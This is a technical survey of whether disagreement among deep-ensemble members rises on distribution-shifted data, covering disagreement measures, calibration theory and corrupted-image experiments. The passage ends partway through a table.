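# Does disagreement between ensemble members rise on shifted data?

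## What disagreement between ensemble members is and how it is measured

A deep ensemble is a group of neural networks, called members, that are trained separately on the same task and whose predictions are averaged. Averaging usually makes the predictions more accurate. Because each member makes its own prediction for every input, we can also measure how much the predictions differ without knowing the correct answer.

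Once a model is in use, it makes predictions on new inputs that nobody has yet checked against the truth. A hospital that runs an image classifier on scans from a new machine would like a warning if those scans differ from the training set. A rise in disagreement between ensemble members could provide that warning with little extra work, but only if disagreement does rise on unfamiliar data. Whether it does depends partly on how one measures disagreement and partly on the baseline the rise must exceed.

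### How members come to differ

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) set out the method that most later work follows. Every network has the same architecture and is trained to the end on the full training set, but each starts from its own random weights and gets the examples in its own random order. The ensemble's prediction is the average of the networks' class probabilities. The paper recommends five networks. Older ensemble methods also give each member its own random resample of the data, but a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and the networks in the paper's experiments did worse with it.

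The members still end up different because the training loss of a neural network has many low points, and tiny differences early in training lead to different ones. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, found that changing a single bit of the initial weights was enough. Studies disagree about which source of randomness matters most. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, concluded that the initial weights dominate and the order of the data adds to them, whereas Summers and Dinneen found that all the sources had similar effects. The standard recipe varies both the initial weights and the data order, so this dispute matters little for the definition.

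The members of an ensemble of this kind are all trained on the same training set. The ensemble therefore captures the randomness of training but not how the predictions would have changed with a different sample of training data, as Jain and Bates (2025) point out in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*. On four classification tasks, they estimated that the missing part was between a fifth and a little over half the size of the part the ensemble captures.

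### Why members should diverge away from the training data

The usual argument for expecting more disagreement on unfamiliar inputs is that training penalises a network only for its outputs on the training inputs. All members fit the same examples, so they should give similar outputs on those examples and on inputs close to them. Far from the examples, the loss does not constrain the output, which depends instead on the network's initial weights and its path through training. These differ between members, so their outputs should diverge.

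Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, credit Lakshminarayanan and colleagues with the idea that ensemble members disagree more on inputs unlike the training data. In their 2016 paper, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues described the ensemble as an average over "multiple models consistent with the training data" and expected high uncertainty on inputs from a completely different dataset, but they did not spell out the mechanism. The clearest early statement comes from Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales (2019), in *Ensemble Distribution Distillation*, who presented it as a goal: ideally, the members' predictions grow more diverse as an input moves further from the training data. *Ensemble Distillation Approaches for Grammatical Error Correction* (2020) states as fact that on out-of-domain inputs the members "will generate inconsistent predictions".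 More recently, Quint (2026), in *Perturb and Correct*, builds an ensemble out of a single trained network by looking for predictors that agree on known data but remain free to disagree elsewhere.

Ensemble members may agree on shifted data even though nothing in training forces them to. They share an architecture, a training set and a training procedure, so they may well extend the same pattern beyond the training data in the same way. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which concerns networks that stand in for engineering simulations, notes that measuring disagreement involves no comparison with the training inputs, so its use for spotting unfamiliar inputs "must be verified empirically". It adds that members that converge to similar solutions will show little spread even where their common prediction is wrong. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep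 Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, observe that demonstrations of members disagreeing on unfamiliar data tend to use toy problems with few dimensions, and they dispute that the idea carries over to large image classifiers.

### Three measures

The simplest measure is the disagreement rate, the share of inputs on which two members predict different classes. With $\hat y_1(x)$ and $\hat y_2(x)$ for the predicted classes and $N$ inputs,

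$$\text{disagreement rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\hat y_1(x_n)\neq \hat y_2(x_n)\right].$$

For larger ensembles, one can average the disagreement rate over all pairs of members. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) uses this rate on familiar, shifted and entirely unfamiliar test sets to check whether the members of a less resource-intensive substitute for a deep ensemble differ at all.

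Less accurate networks have more room to disagree. Fort and colleagues derived a formula for the disagreement rate of two networks whose predictions are unrelated apart from their accuracy. With ten classes, it gives about 19% when both networks are 90% accurate and about 62% when both are 60% accurate. Real networks disagree less often than this. To compare networks of different accuracy, Fort and colleagues divide the disagreement rate by the network's error. Measuring that error on new data requires labels, so this correction isn't possible without them.

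The disagreement rate also ignores probabilities. Mutual information takes them into account. Let $p_m(c)$ be the probability that member $m$ gives to class $c$ for some input, and $\bar p(c)$ the average over the $M$ members. The entropy of a prediction, $H(p)=-\sum_c p(c)\log_2 p(c)$, is zero bits when all the probability sits on one class and one bit when it splits evenly between two. One natural way to measure how far the members lie apart is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another) from each member to the average:

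$$\frac1M\sum_m \sum_c p_m(c)\log_2\frac{p_m(c)}{\bar p(c)}.$$

Split the logarithm into $\log_2 p_m(c)$ and $-\log_2 \bar p(c)$. The first part sums to minus the average entropy of the members. In the other part, averaging $p_m(c)$ over the members just gives $\bar p(c)$, so that part is the entropy of the averaged prediction. Hence

$$\text{mutual information} = H(\bar p) - \frac1M\sum_m H(p_m),$$

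or, the other way round,

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total uncertainty}} = \underbrace{\frac1M\sum_m H(p_m)}_{\text{average member uncertainty}} + \text{mutual information}.$$

Because the divergence is never negative, neither is mutual information, which is zero only when all members give the same probabilities. If you pick a member at random and draw a label from its prediction, mutual information is how many bits you learn about the label from knowing which member you picked.

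Many papers call mutual information "knowledge" or "epistemic" uncertainty, meaning uncertainty that more data would reduce. They call the average member uncertainty "data" or "aleatoric" uncertainty, meaning uncertainty that comes from ambiguity in the inputs. Using those names assumes that members disagree where knowledge is lacking, which is the question here, so the plain names are safer. Jain and Bates use mutual information throughout but note that it has known drawbacks as a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

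Jensen–Shannon divergence is another name for the same quantity, but Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, and later Fort and colleagues, define it as a sum over members without dividing by $M$, which makes the figures five times larger for five members. Some papers also use natural logarithms, which make the figures about 30% smaller than in bits.

Ensemble variance is the spread of the members' outputs around their mean. For class probabilities, Abe and colleagues add up the variances over the classes:

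$$V=\sum_c \frac1M\sum_m \left(p_m(c)-\bar p(c)\right)^2.$$

Ensemble variance $V$ has a similar decomposition, with $U(p)=1-\sum_c p(c)^2$ in place of entropy. Like entropy, $U$ is zero for a certain prediction and grows as the probability spreads out. Since the variance of a quantity is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean, $U(\bar p)$ equals the average of $U(p_m)$ plus $V$. Abe and colleagues also point out that the ensemble's Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the true answer, is better than the members' average score by exactly $V$, whatever the true answer is.

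When the task is to predict a number, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues have each member output a mean $\mu_m$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2$. The variance of the combined prediction is then the average of the $\sigma_m^2$ plus the variance of the $\mu_m$, which is the same split as before. Many practitioners train members that output only a number and treat the spread of those numbers as the whole uncertainty. This can greatly understate the uncertainty. On one dataset of song release years, intervals built this way to cover 80% of the test observations covered 20%.

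### Two members, two classes

These measures can differ, as the example below shows. Each row gives the probabilities that two members assign to two classes for one input.

| Member A | Member B | Same predicted class? | Total uncertainty (bits) | Average member uncertainty (bits) | Mutual information (bits) | Ensemble variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | no | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
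| (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) | no | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | tie | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | (0.99, 0.01) | yes | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | (0.55, 0.45) | yes | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.10 |

The pairs at 0.9 and at 0.6 count equally towards the disagreement rate, and their averaged predictions are both an even split. But mutual information is about eighteen times higher for the 0.9 pair, whose members confidently predict opposite classes, than for the 0.6 pair, whose members also predict opposite classes but are nearly undecided. The pair in the last row doesn't count towards the disagreement rate, since both members predict the same class, yet its mutual information is eight times that of the 0.6 pair. A shift could therefore move the disagreement rate and mutual information in opposite directions.

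Mutual information is exactly zero when two members both predict (0.5, 0.5) and when both predict (0.99, 0.01), because in each case the members agree. Total uncertainty is higher in the first case, where both members are unsure. Neither measure would show that two members predicting (0.99, 0.01) were both wrong.

With two classes, total uncertainty cannot exceed one bit, so mutual information cannot exceed one bit minus the average member uncertainty. The 0.6 pair reaches this limit, which is only 0.03 bits because its members are so unsure. Xia and Bouganis note more generally that members need to be confident to differ much. If an unfamiliar input makes every member unsure, mutual information can stay low or even fall while total uncertainty rises.

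### Kinds of shift

Shifted data are inputs from a different distribution than the training data, and data from the training distribution are in-distribution. The easiest way to produce a shift is to corrupt the images in an ordinary test set with effects such as blur, fog or noise. Fort and colleagues use two standard collections of corrupted images. CIFAR-10-C applies 19 types of corruption at five intensities to the small ten-class photographs of CIFAR-10, and ImageNet-C applies 15 types to the thousand-class photographs of ImageNet. Corruption is convenient because the correct labels carry over from the undamaged images and the experimenter controls the severity, but corrupted images may not closely resemble the inputs a deployed model receives.

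Re-collecting a test set produces a subtler shift. For CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, researchers gathered and labelled new test images by the same procedure as the originals, but networks trained on the original data tend to do worse on them. A shift like this, with the same classes and inputs that still resemble the training data, is called a near shift. CINIC-10 goes further, keeping the classes of CIFAR-10 but taking its images from ImageNet. Shifts also occur without design in field data, when the same task is done at a new site, such as another hospital, or with another camera, or when data come from the same source after the world or the equipment has changed.

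Far-out inputs, such as an image of no known class or a measurement far outside the training range, are unlike anything in the training data. The literature uses "out-of-distribution" loosely, so results that seem to conflict sometimes concern different kinds of data. Abe and colleagues apply the term to CINIC-10 and to corrupted images, while Xia and Bouganis reserve it for inputs from classes the network did not learn.

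Comparisons of performance across a shift also use calibration and the probit transform. Calibration is how closely a network's stated probabilities match how often its predictions are right. For example, 80% of the predictions that a well-calibrated network makes with 80% confidence are correct. A network can be accurate but badly calibrated, or well calibrated but inaccurate. The probit transform rescales percentages using the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It turns 50% into 0, 84.1% into 1 and 97.7% into 2, which spreads out values near 100% and makes differences between good networks easier to see.

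### What "rises" could mean

The claim that disagreement rises on shifted data covers three separate questions.

1. Is the average disagreement higher on the shifted data than on in-distribution data?
2. Is it higher than the members' own uncertainty would lead one to expect?
3. Does it go up when accuracy goes down?

Average disagreement can rise on shifted data just because more of the inputs make each member uncertain. Suppose that 10% of a camera's images are blurry, and that mutual information averages 0.10 bits on blurry images and 0.01 on sharp ones. The overall average is 0.019 bits. On a camera that blurs half its images, the average is 0.055, nearly three times as high, even though the members disagree no more on each blurry image than before. A single network's own uncertainty might have signaled the change about as well, with much less computation. To check for this, Abe and colleagues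 compare shifted and in-distribution inputs that have the same average member uncertainty. If the training data keep the members in agreement, disagreement should still be higher on the shifted inputs in that comparison.

Disagreement can rise on data that the ensemble still classifies well, which is a false alarm, and accuracy can collapse with hardly any rise in disagreement if the members make the same mistakes. In theory, two separately trained networks disagree about as often as each of them errs, but this result depends on conditions that a shift may break. When images belong to no known class, every prediction is wrong, so disagreement can only help separate those images from familiar ones.

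## What theory predicts about disagreement on shifted data

Two networks that both classify an input correctly must agree, so they can disagree only on inputs that at least one of them gets wrong. This links the disagreement rate to error, and much of the theory concerns how closely disagreement tracks error.

### The room that errors leave

Suppose two networks each misclassify a share $e$ of the inputs. Their disagreement rate can be anywhere from 0, if they make identical mistakes, to $2e$, if they are never wrong on the same input. Two networks with 5% error on in-distribution data can therefore disagree on at most 10% of the inputs. If their error rises to 30% on shifted data, they can disagree on up to 60%, but they could still agree on everything.

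Where real networks fall in this range depends on how much their mistakes overlap. The formula that Fort and colleagues derived for networks whose mistakes are unrelated provides a useful reference point. For networks with accuracies $a^*$ and $a$ on a task with $C$ classes, it gives the disagreement rate

$$d = (1-a^*)\,a + (1-a)\,a^* + (1-a^*)(1-a)\,\frac{C-2}{C-1}.$$

The first two terms cover the inputs that only one network gets right, and the last term covers the inputs that both get wrong. If each network picks one of the $C-1$ wrong classes at random, they pick the same one with probability $1/(C-1)$.

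With ten classes and two networks at 90% accuracy, the terms are 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01, which add up to the 19% mentioned earlier. At 50% accuracy, the terms are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.22, and the networks disagree on about 72%. The mistakes are unrelated in both cases, so the disagreement rate nearly quadruples only because the networks make more mistakes. Blurring or otherwise corrupting images makes networks less accurate, and that alone could raise the disagreement rate.

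Fort and colleagues call this formula the best case, since an ensemble gains most from members whose mistakes are unrelated. Real networks disagree less often than the formula predicts, probably partly because some images are hard for every network.

With two classes, the last term disappears, because two networks that are both wrong must have picked the same class. For two equally accurate networks, the formula becomes $2a(1-a)$, which peaks at 50% accuracy. Two networks that are each 80% accurate would disagree on 32% of inputs, and so would two that are each 20% accurate. A shift can push a two-class model below 50%, for example if a background that used to appear with one class now appears with the other. Disagreement would then fall as accuracy got worse. With ten classes, predicted disagreement keeps rising as accuracy falls to 10%, the level of random guessing.

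### When disagreement equals error

Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found that members of a deep ensemble disagree almost as often as they err, even though they share a training set and so might be expected to make mostly the same mistakes. Nakkiran and Bansal had earlier reported this equality between disagreement and error for networks trained on separate datasets.

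Jiang and colleagues trained pairs of image classifiers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (which has 100 classes) and SVHN (photographed digits), varying settings such as network width, learning rate and batch size. When the two networks in a pair differed only in their initial weights or in the order of the data, their error was typically between 1 and 1.3 times their disagreement rate. In one set of CIFAR-10 runs with 10,000 training images, networks with different initial weights had an average error of 33.7% and disagreed on 30.7% of the test images. Networks with that error could disagree on up to 67% of images, and would disagree on about 55% if their mistakes were unrelated.

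The equality did not always hold, even without a shift. Fully connected networks trained on all of MNIST, a simple dataset of handwritten digits, deviated from it more, but the deviation disappeared when they were trained on only 2,000 images.

Jiang and colleagues also proved a theorem that connects the equality to calibration. It concerns the ensemble of all the networks that a training procedure could produce with different random seeds. This ensemble is calibrated if the share of networks that predict a class matches how often that class is correct. For example, among the inputs that 80% of the networks classify as "cat", 80% should be cats. The theorem is that if the ensemble is calibrated on some data, then the average disagreement rate between two of its networks on those data equals the average error of one network.

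The proof is short when there are only two classes, A and B. It starts with all the inputs on which a share $q$ of the networks votes for A.

- Two randomly chosen networks disagree on such an input if one votes for A and the other for B. This happens with probability $q(1-q)+(1-q)q = 2q(1-q)$.
- Because the ensemble is calibrated, a share $q$ of these inputs really belongs to A. On those inputs, a randomly chosen network is wrong with probability $1-q$. The remaining share, $1-q$, belongs to B, and there the network is wrong with probability $q$. The overall error is again $2q(1-q)$.

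For $q=0.8$, the disagreement rate and the error rate are both 32%. The two rates are equal for every value of $q$, so they are equal over the whole dataset. In a calibrated ensemble, the true label behaves like the vote of one more network, so a network disagrees with the true label as often as it disagrees with another network.

The proof does not require the test data to resemble the training data. If an ensemble stays calibrated on shifted data, its average disagreement rate must rise by exactly as much as its average error. The theorem holds for any kind of model and any source of difference between members, and it needs calibration only on average over the classes.

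However, the equality is between averages over inputs. Nakkiran and Bansal found that disagreement is higher than error on many individual inputs and lower on many others, and that the differences roughly cancel. The theorem also averages over many pairs of networks. In practice, a single pair came close to that average, which surprised Jiang and colleagues because an ensemble of two is badly calibrated. An uncalibrated ensemble can also satisfy the equality by accident, when its overconfidence on some inputs offsets its underconfidence on others.

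### Photos, art, cartoons and sketches

Jiang and colleagues tested the equality on shifted data with PACS, a dataset of photos, art, cartoons and sketches covering the same seven classes. They trained five pairs of networks on each kind of image and tested every pair on all four kinds. All the networks were pretrained on ImageNet, and the two in each pair started with different weights only in the last layer. Each table cell below gives the average error, then the average disagreement rate, in percent.

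| Trained on | Tested on photos | Tested on art | Tested on cartoons | Tested on sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photos | 2 / 3 | 33 / 26 | 67 / 21 | 72 / 25 |
| Art | 5 / 6 | 5 / 7 | 32 / 25 | 39 / 36 |
| Cartoons | 14 / 13 | 26 / 25 | 3 / 4 | 27 / 24 |
| Sketches | 52 / 29 | 52 / 41 | 31 / 26 | 4 / 5 |

Jiang and colleagues judged that disagreement approximately equalled error in all cases except when networks trained on photos were tested on cartoons or sketches, and when networks trained on sketches were tested on photos. This is somewhat generous, since networks trained on sketches misclassified 52% of art images but disagreed on only 41% of them.

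Average disagreement rose in eleven of the twelve shifts. The exception was the shift from art to photos, where error did not rise either. Even in the three cases where the equality failed, the disagreement rate was six to eight times its level on the kind of image the networks had trained on. An alarm triggered by a clear rise in disagreement would have caught all eleven shifts that raised error.

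The size of the rise was much less informative. Networks trained on photos made about twice as many errors on cartoons and sketches as on art, yet they disagreed about equally often on all three. The small differences between those disagreement rates are within the variation between pairs of networks. The equality would have predicted an error of 21% on cartoons, but the actual error was 67%.

On the kind of image they had trained on, the networks disagreed slightly more often than they erred. On shifted images, they disagreed less often than they erred in eleven of the twelve cases, as one would expect from networks that become overconfident. Jiang and colleagues described these results as preliminary, and five pairs per kind of image is a small sample.

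### Overconfidence hides errors

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, rewrote the theorem in a form that shows why. They define the predicted accuracy of an ensemble as the accuracy that its networks would have on average if the true labels occurred as often as the vote shares imply. The average disagreement rate is exactly one minus this predicted accuracy, while the average error is one minus the actual accuracy. So

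$$\text{error} - \text{disagreement rate} = \text{predicted accuracy} - \text{actual accuracy}.$$

If the votes are more one-sided than they should be, predicted accuracy is too high and the disagreement rate understates the error by the same amount. For the networks trained on photos and tested on cartoons, predicted accuracy was 79% but actual accuracy was 33%.

If 90% of the networks vote for one class and 10% for the other on every image in a two-class dataset, two randomly chosen networks disagree on 18% of the images on average, whatever the correct labels are. If the majority is right on 90% of the images, the average error is also 18%. If a shift leaves the votes unchanged but the majority is now right on only half the images, the average error rises to 50%, while the disagreement rate stays at 18%.

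The reliability of the equality therefore depends on calibration. Jiang and colleagues proved that the gap between the disagreement rate and the error cannot exceed the ensemble's calibration error, which measures how far the vote shares are from the frequencies of the correct classes. Kirsch and Gal objected that this calibration error grows in the situations where people would want to use the equality. They trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tracked calibration as they added test images in order of increasing disagreement. Calibration got worse by all three of their measures as disagreement increased, both on CIFAR-10 and on the shifted images of CINIC-10, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10.

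Checking calibration on new data also requires labels, and anyone who has the labels can measure the error directly. Kirsch and Gal call the approach circular for this reason. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to the final version of their paper after reading a draft of the objection, though they think it is reasonable to assume calibration on in-distribution data.

The objection weakens the theoretical guarantee more than it weakens the observed link between disagreement and error. In the experiments by Kirsch and Gal, the gap between error and disagreement levelled off as disagreement grew, and error rose almost linearly with disagreement. The calibration error can also be far larger than the gap. For networks trained on cartoons and tested on art, the calibration error was 0.11 and the gap was 0.002. Calibration therefore doesn't explain why disagreement tracks error as well as it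 does. It also doesn't explain agreement-on-the-line, the finding that, after a probit transform, the agreement of pairs of networks on shifted data is a linear function of their agreement on in-distribution data.

Kirsch and Gal also conclude that the disagreement rate reflects total uncertainty. Members whose predictions lie near the decision boundary, like the 0.6 pair in the earlier table, can vote for different classes even when mutual information is close to zero. A shift that only adds ambiguous images can therefore raise the disagreement rate, so a rise doesn't show that the members have learned different things.

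The theorem also links disagreement to error for a single network. If one draws two labels at random from a calibrated network's probabilities, the labels differ as often as a single drawn label is wrong.

### Spread among very wide networks

The theory so far relates the disagreement rate to error, but it doesn't explain why members should differ on unfamiliar inputs. To explain this, theorists study networks simple enough to analyse, usually ones that predict a number and have far more parameters than training examples. Such networks can fit the training data exactly in many ways. The usual view is that ensemble variance shows where the data don't determine the answer, since with unlimited data all members should converge on the same prediction.

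He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, start from a known result about infinitely wide networks trained with squared error. Let $X$ be the training inputs, $Y$ their correct values and $f_0$ the random function that a network computes before training. The neural tangent kernel, $\Theta$, measures how much a training step on one input changes the output on another. After training, a member predicts

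$$f(x)=\underbrace{\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\,Y}_{\text{the same for every member}}+\underbrace{f_0(x)-\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}f_0(X)}_{\text{different for each member}}.$$

On a training input, the second part is zero and the members agree exactly. If $\Theta(x,X)$ is zero, training does not change the prediction at $x$, so the second part is just $f_0(x)$ and the members differ as much as they did before training. This makes precise the usual argument that members diverge where the training data don't constrain them. How much training changes predictions well outside the training range depends on the kernel, and therefore on the architecture.

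The training labels $Y$ do not appear in the part that differs between members, so in this limit the spread depends on where the training inputs lie but not on $Y$. If the correct answers change while the inputs stay the same, the predictions become wrong but the spread does not change.

He and colleagues also asked whether the spread matches Bayesian uncertainty, which is the variety that remains among possible functions after discarding those inconsistent with the data. The spread of an ordinary ensemble does not correspond to any such calculation, even at infinite width, because it involves two different kernels. One describes how the outputs of untrained networks vary together, while $\Theta$ describes how training on one input affects the outputs on others. The Bayesian interpretation works only if the two kernels are proportional.

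They add to each member a random function that training doesn't change, which supplies the missing variation. They proved that at infinite width the modified ensembles make more conservative predictions than ordinary ones. By this Bayesian standard, the members of an ordinary ensemble agree too much. With networks of realistic size, the modified ensembles could also outperform ordinary ones on various out-of-distribution data.

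Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024) challenge the usual view more directly in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*. They study random feature models, which are like neural networks whose hidden layers are random and fixed, so that only the last layer is trained. Each ensemble member draws its own random features, and has more of them than there are training examples. They prove that, under mild conditions, the average of infinitely many such members makes exactly the same predictions as one infinitely wide model trained on the same data.

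Since the mean of the members is the infinitely wide model, ensemble variance measures the expected change in a member's prediction if the member were made much bigger. If the variance is low, a bigger model would probably give much the same answer, but that answer could still be wrong.

Whether ensemble variance also measures a lack of knowledge depends on the random features. If they follow a Gaussian distribution, the variance at an input $x$ is

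$$r^2(x)\cdot\frac{\lVert h\rVert^2}{D-N-1},$$

where $D$ is the number of features in each member, $N$ is the number of training examples and $\lVert h\rVert^2$ measures the complexity of the infinitely wide model. Only $r^2(x)$ depends on the input. It is the standard Bayesian measure of what the training data leave uncertain, and it is zero on training inputs. In this special case, both interpretations are correct, and comparing the variance at two inputs shows which of them the data pin down less.

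The second factor depends on the size of the members. With six training examples, going from 200 features to 400 raises $D-N-1$ from 193 to 393, which roughly halves the variance everywhere if nothing else changes. The members then disagree less, even though the data constrain the predictions no more than before. A threshold for ensemble variance that works for one network size may therefore fail for another.

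For other features, such as those of the common ReLU activation, the variance no longer follows $r^2(x)$. Dern and colleagues compared the two on a toy problem with six training examples and found that they differed substantially across the range of inputs. Ensemble variance is therefore not guaranteed, in general, to be highest where the data are sparsest. It may still rise on shifted data, but whether it does, and by how much, has to be measured for a given network and shift.

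These results come from regression with models that train only their last layer, whereas most deep ensembles in the shift experiments classify images and train every layer. However, Dern and colleagues found that ensembles of ordinary neural networks behaved much like single larger networks when predicting California house prices. They also cite Abe and colleagues, who found that the predictions of image classifier ensembles correlated closely with those of a single wider network on both in-distribution and shifted data.

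## Experiments with deliberately corrupted images

Theory does not determine the size of any rise in disagreement, so it has to be measured. It is easiest to measure on corrupted images. The networks train only on undamaged images, so any change in their predictions comes from the corruption.

### The corrupted test sets

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich released CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C in 2019. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) lists the 15 standard corruptions in four groups. Noise changes pixels at random. Blur imitates a camera that is out of focus, moving, zooming or behind frosted glass. The weather group covers snow, frost, fog and brightness, and the digital group covers low contrast, stretching, coarse pixels and JPEG compression.

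Each corruption type comes at five intensities, from 1 (mild) to 5 (severe). CIFAR-10-C contains 10,000 images for each type and intensity, according to *Distribution Mismatch Correction for Improved Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), so its 19 types total 950,000 images.

Severe corruption can make images very hard to classify. In *Stochastic Nonlinearities Improve Uncertainty Estimation* (2026), a deep ensemble classified 85% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under Gaussian noise of intensity 1, 43% at intensity 3 and 16% at intensity 5, where random guessing would give 10%. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out intensity 5 of ImageNet-C because the damage often hides the object. It is reasonable for an ensemble to become unsure about such an image, since the labeled object is no longer visible.

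Some mild corruptions cause little disagreement. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) has a varied pool of classifiers vote on corrupted images. The benchmark keeps 30 of 37 candidate combinations of corruption and intensity, because several mild ones produced negligible uncertainty about the label.

### Total uncertainty across 80 corruption settings

The best-known experiment with corrupted images comes from Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*. They used 16 types of corruption, each at five intensities, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They compared ensembles of ten networks with single networks and several other methods of estimating uncertainty.

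Accuracy and calibration got worse for every method as the corruption became more severe. The methods had similarly low calibration errors under mild corruption, but the ensembles had the highest accuracy and the lowest calibration errors when it was severe. Most of the benefit came from the first five members, although going up to 50 still helped a little. Single networks with twice as many filters did no better than the smaller ones under medium or severe corruption, so the ensemble's advantage doesn't come simply from having more parameters.

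The next table gives the results for a single network and for the ensemble. Ovadia and colleagues reported the quartiles of the scores across all corrupted versions of each dataset. Lower is better for both calibration error and Brier score. The last column, the difference between the two Brier scores, is not in the paper.

| Dataset | Quartile | Calibration error, single network | Calibration error, ensemble | Brier score, single network | Brier score, ensemble | Brier difference |
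|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 25th | 0.057 | 0.031 | 0.243 | 0.165 | 0.078 |
| CIFAR-10 | median | 0.127 | 0.037 | 0.425 | 0.299 | 0.126 |
| CIFAR-10 | 75th | 0.288 | 0.110 | 0.747 | 0.572 | 0.175 |
| ImageNet | 25th | 0.057 | 0.022 | 0.553 | 0.503 | 0.050 |
| ImageNet | median | 0.102 | 0.032 | 0.733 | 0.667 | 0.066 |
| ImageNet | 75th | 0.164 | 0.053 | 0.914 | 0.835 | 0.079 |

Ovadia and colleagues also tested the methods on images from entirely different datasets. They tested networks trained on handwritten digits on notMNIST, a collection of letters, and networks trained on CIFAR-10 on the house numbers of SVHN. On notMNIST, most methods gave predictions with very low entropy, which means they were confidently wrong. On SVHN, the ensembles' predictions had high entropy, but those from temperature scaling had the highest. Temperature scaling softens all of a single network's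 probabilities by one constant, which researchers choose using held-out data from the original distribution.

Ovadia and colleagues measured accuracy, calibration, confidence and the entropy of the averaged prediction. They did not measure disagreement between ensemble members, although later work often cites this paper as evidence that it rises on shifted data. The entropy of the averaged prediction is total uncertainty, which also rises when all the members become unsure in the same way. On SVHN, the temperature-scaled network had the highest entropy, even though it is a single model and so has no disagreement between members.

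The Brier scores still allow a rough estimate of disagreement, because the ensemble's score is lower than its members' average score by exactly the variance of their predictions. If the single network is about as good as a typical member, the last column of the table approximates that variance. This estimate more than doubles between the 25th and the 75th percentile on CIFAR-10 and rises by more than half on ImageNet. It is rough because the quartiles for the single network and the ensemble may come from different corruptions.

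Over the same range, the single network's Brier score triples on CIFAR-10 and rises by about two thirds on ImageNet. As a share of that score, the estimated variance falls from 32% to 23% on CIFAR-10 and stays at about 9% on ImageNet, so it grows no faster than the members' losses.

Ovadia and colleagues also ran a test without images. They trained networks to predict clicks on advertisements, then replaced a growing share of the category values, such as codes for the type of ad, with random ones. They compared ensembles with dropout, which makes many predictions with one network by switching off random parts of it each time. Ensembles had the best Brier score at most levels of corruption, but dropout did better once the share passed 60%.

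### Disagreement among five training runs

Fort and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 five times from different random starting weights. They measured disagreement on the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C by calculating the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the five sets of predictions at each corruption intensity. The divergence rose with intensity.

Fort and colleagues also calculated the divergence for sets of five predictors that took less compute to train because all five came from one training run. Some were snapshots from that run, and others were random variations on its final weights. The independent runs diverged most at every intensity, and the gap widened under corruption. Averaging nearly identical predictors cannot correct their overconfidence, and Fort and colleagues concluded that the greater divergence of independent runs explains why Ovadia and colleagues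 found ensembles to be better than other methods on shifted data.

The paper gives exact figures only for SVHN:

| How the five predictors were obtained | Sum over members, as printed | Divided by five |
|---|---|---|
| Independent training runs | 0.384 | 0.077 |
| Steps in random directions from one solution | 0.155 | 0.031 |
| Snapshots from one training run | 0.153 | 0.031 |
| Low-rank Gaussian around one solution | 0.087 | 0.017 |
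| Diagonal Gaussian around one solution | 0.034 | 0.007 |

The last column is the one to compare with mutual information in other papers. Five members that each confidently chose a different class would score 1.61 in natural logarithms, or 2.32 in bits. On images from outside the classes they had learned, the independent runs scored 0.077, at most 5% of that score. Whether disagreement can pick out such images is a separate question from whether it rises under corruption.

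The network in this experiment was only about 71% accurate on undamaged images, so the ensemble members were already making many mistakes before any corruption. The rise in disagreement may be a different size for a network that starts at 95%. Fort and colleagues also reported the divergence without correcting for accuracy, so their graph shows whether average disagreement rises but not whether it rises faster than error.

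### Comparing disagreement with error

Extra errors alone can raise an ensemble's average disagreement. In *Structured Ensembles* (2021), the members of a deep ensemble had a diversity score of 5.73 on ordinary test images that they classified correctly and 32.89 on those that they got wrong. If corruption raised the share of wrong images from 5% to 40% but left both scores unchanged, the average score over all images would rise from 7.1 to 16.6.

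Fort and colleagues correct for this by dividing the disagreement rate $d$ by the error rate $1-a$, where $a$ is accuracy. A value of 1 means two networks disagree as often as each errs, and 0 means they always agree. They applied this measure to uncorrupted test images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. At a given accuracy, independently trained networks differed more than networks derived from a single training run, and the gap was wider for harder tasks and more powerful networks.

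Under corruption, the measure needs care, because its ceiling moves with accuracy. For two equally accurate networks whose mistakes are unrelated, the formula for the disagreement rate in the previous section gives

$$\frac{d}{1-a} = 2a + (1-a)\,\frac{C-2}{C-1}.$$

With ten classes, this works out as follows.

| Accuracy of both networks | Disagreement rate if mistakes are unrelated | Divided by error |
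|---|---|---|
| 90% | 19% | 1.89 |
| 70% | 50% | 1.67 |
| 50% | 72% | 1.44 |
| 30% | 86% | 1.22 |
| 10% | 90% | 1.00 |

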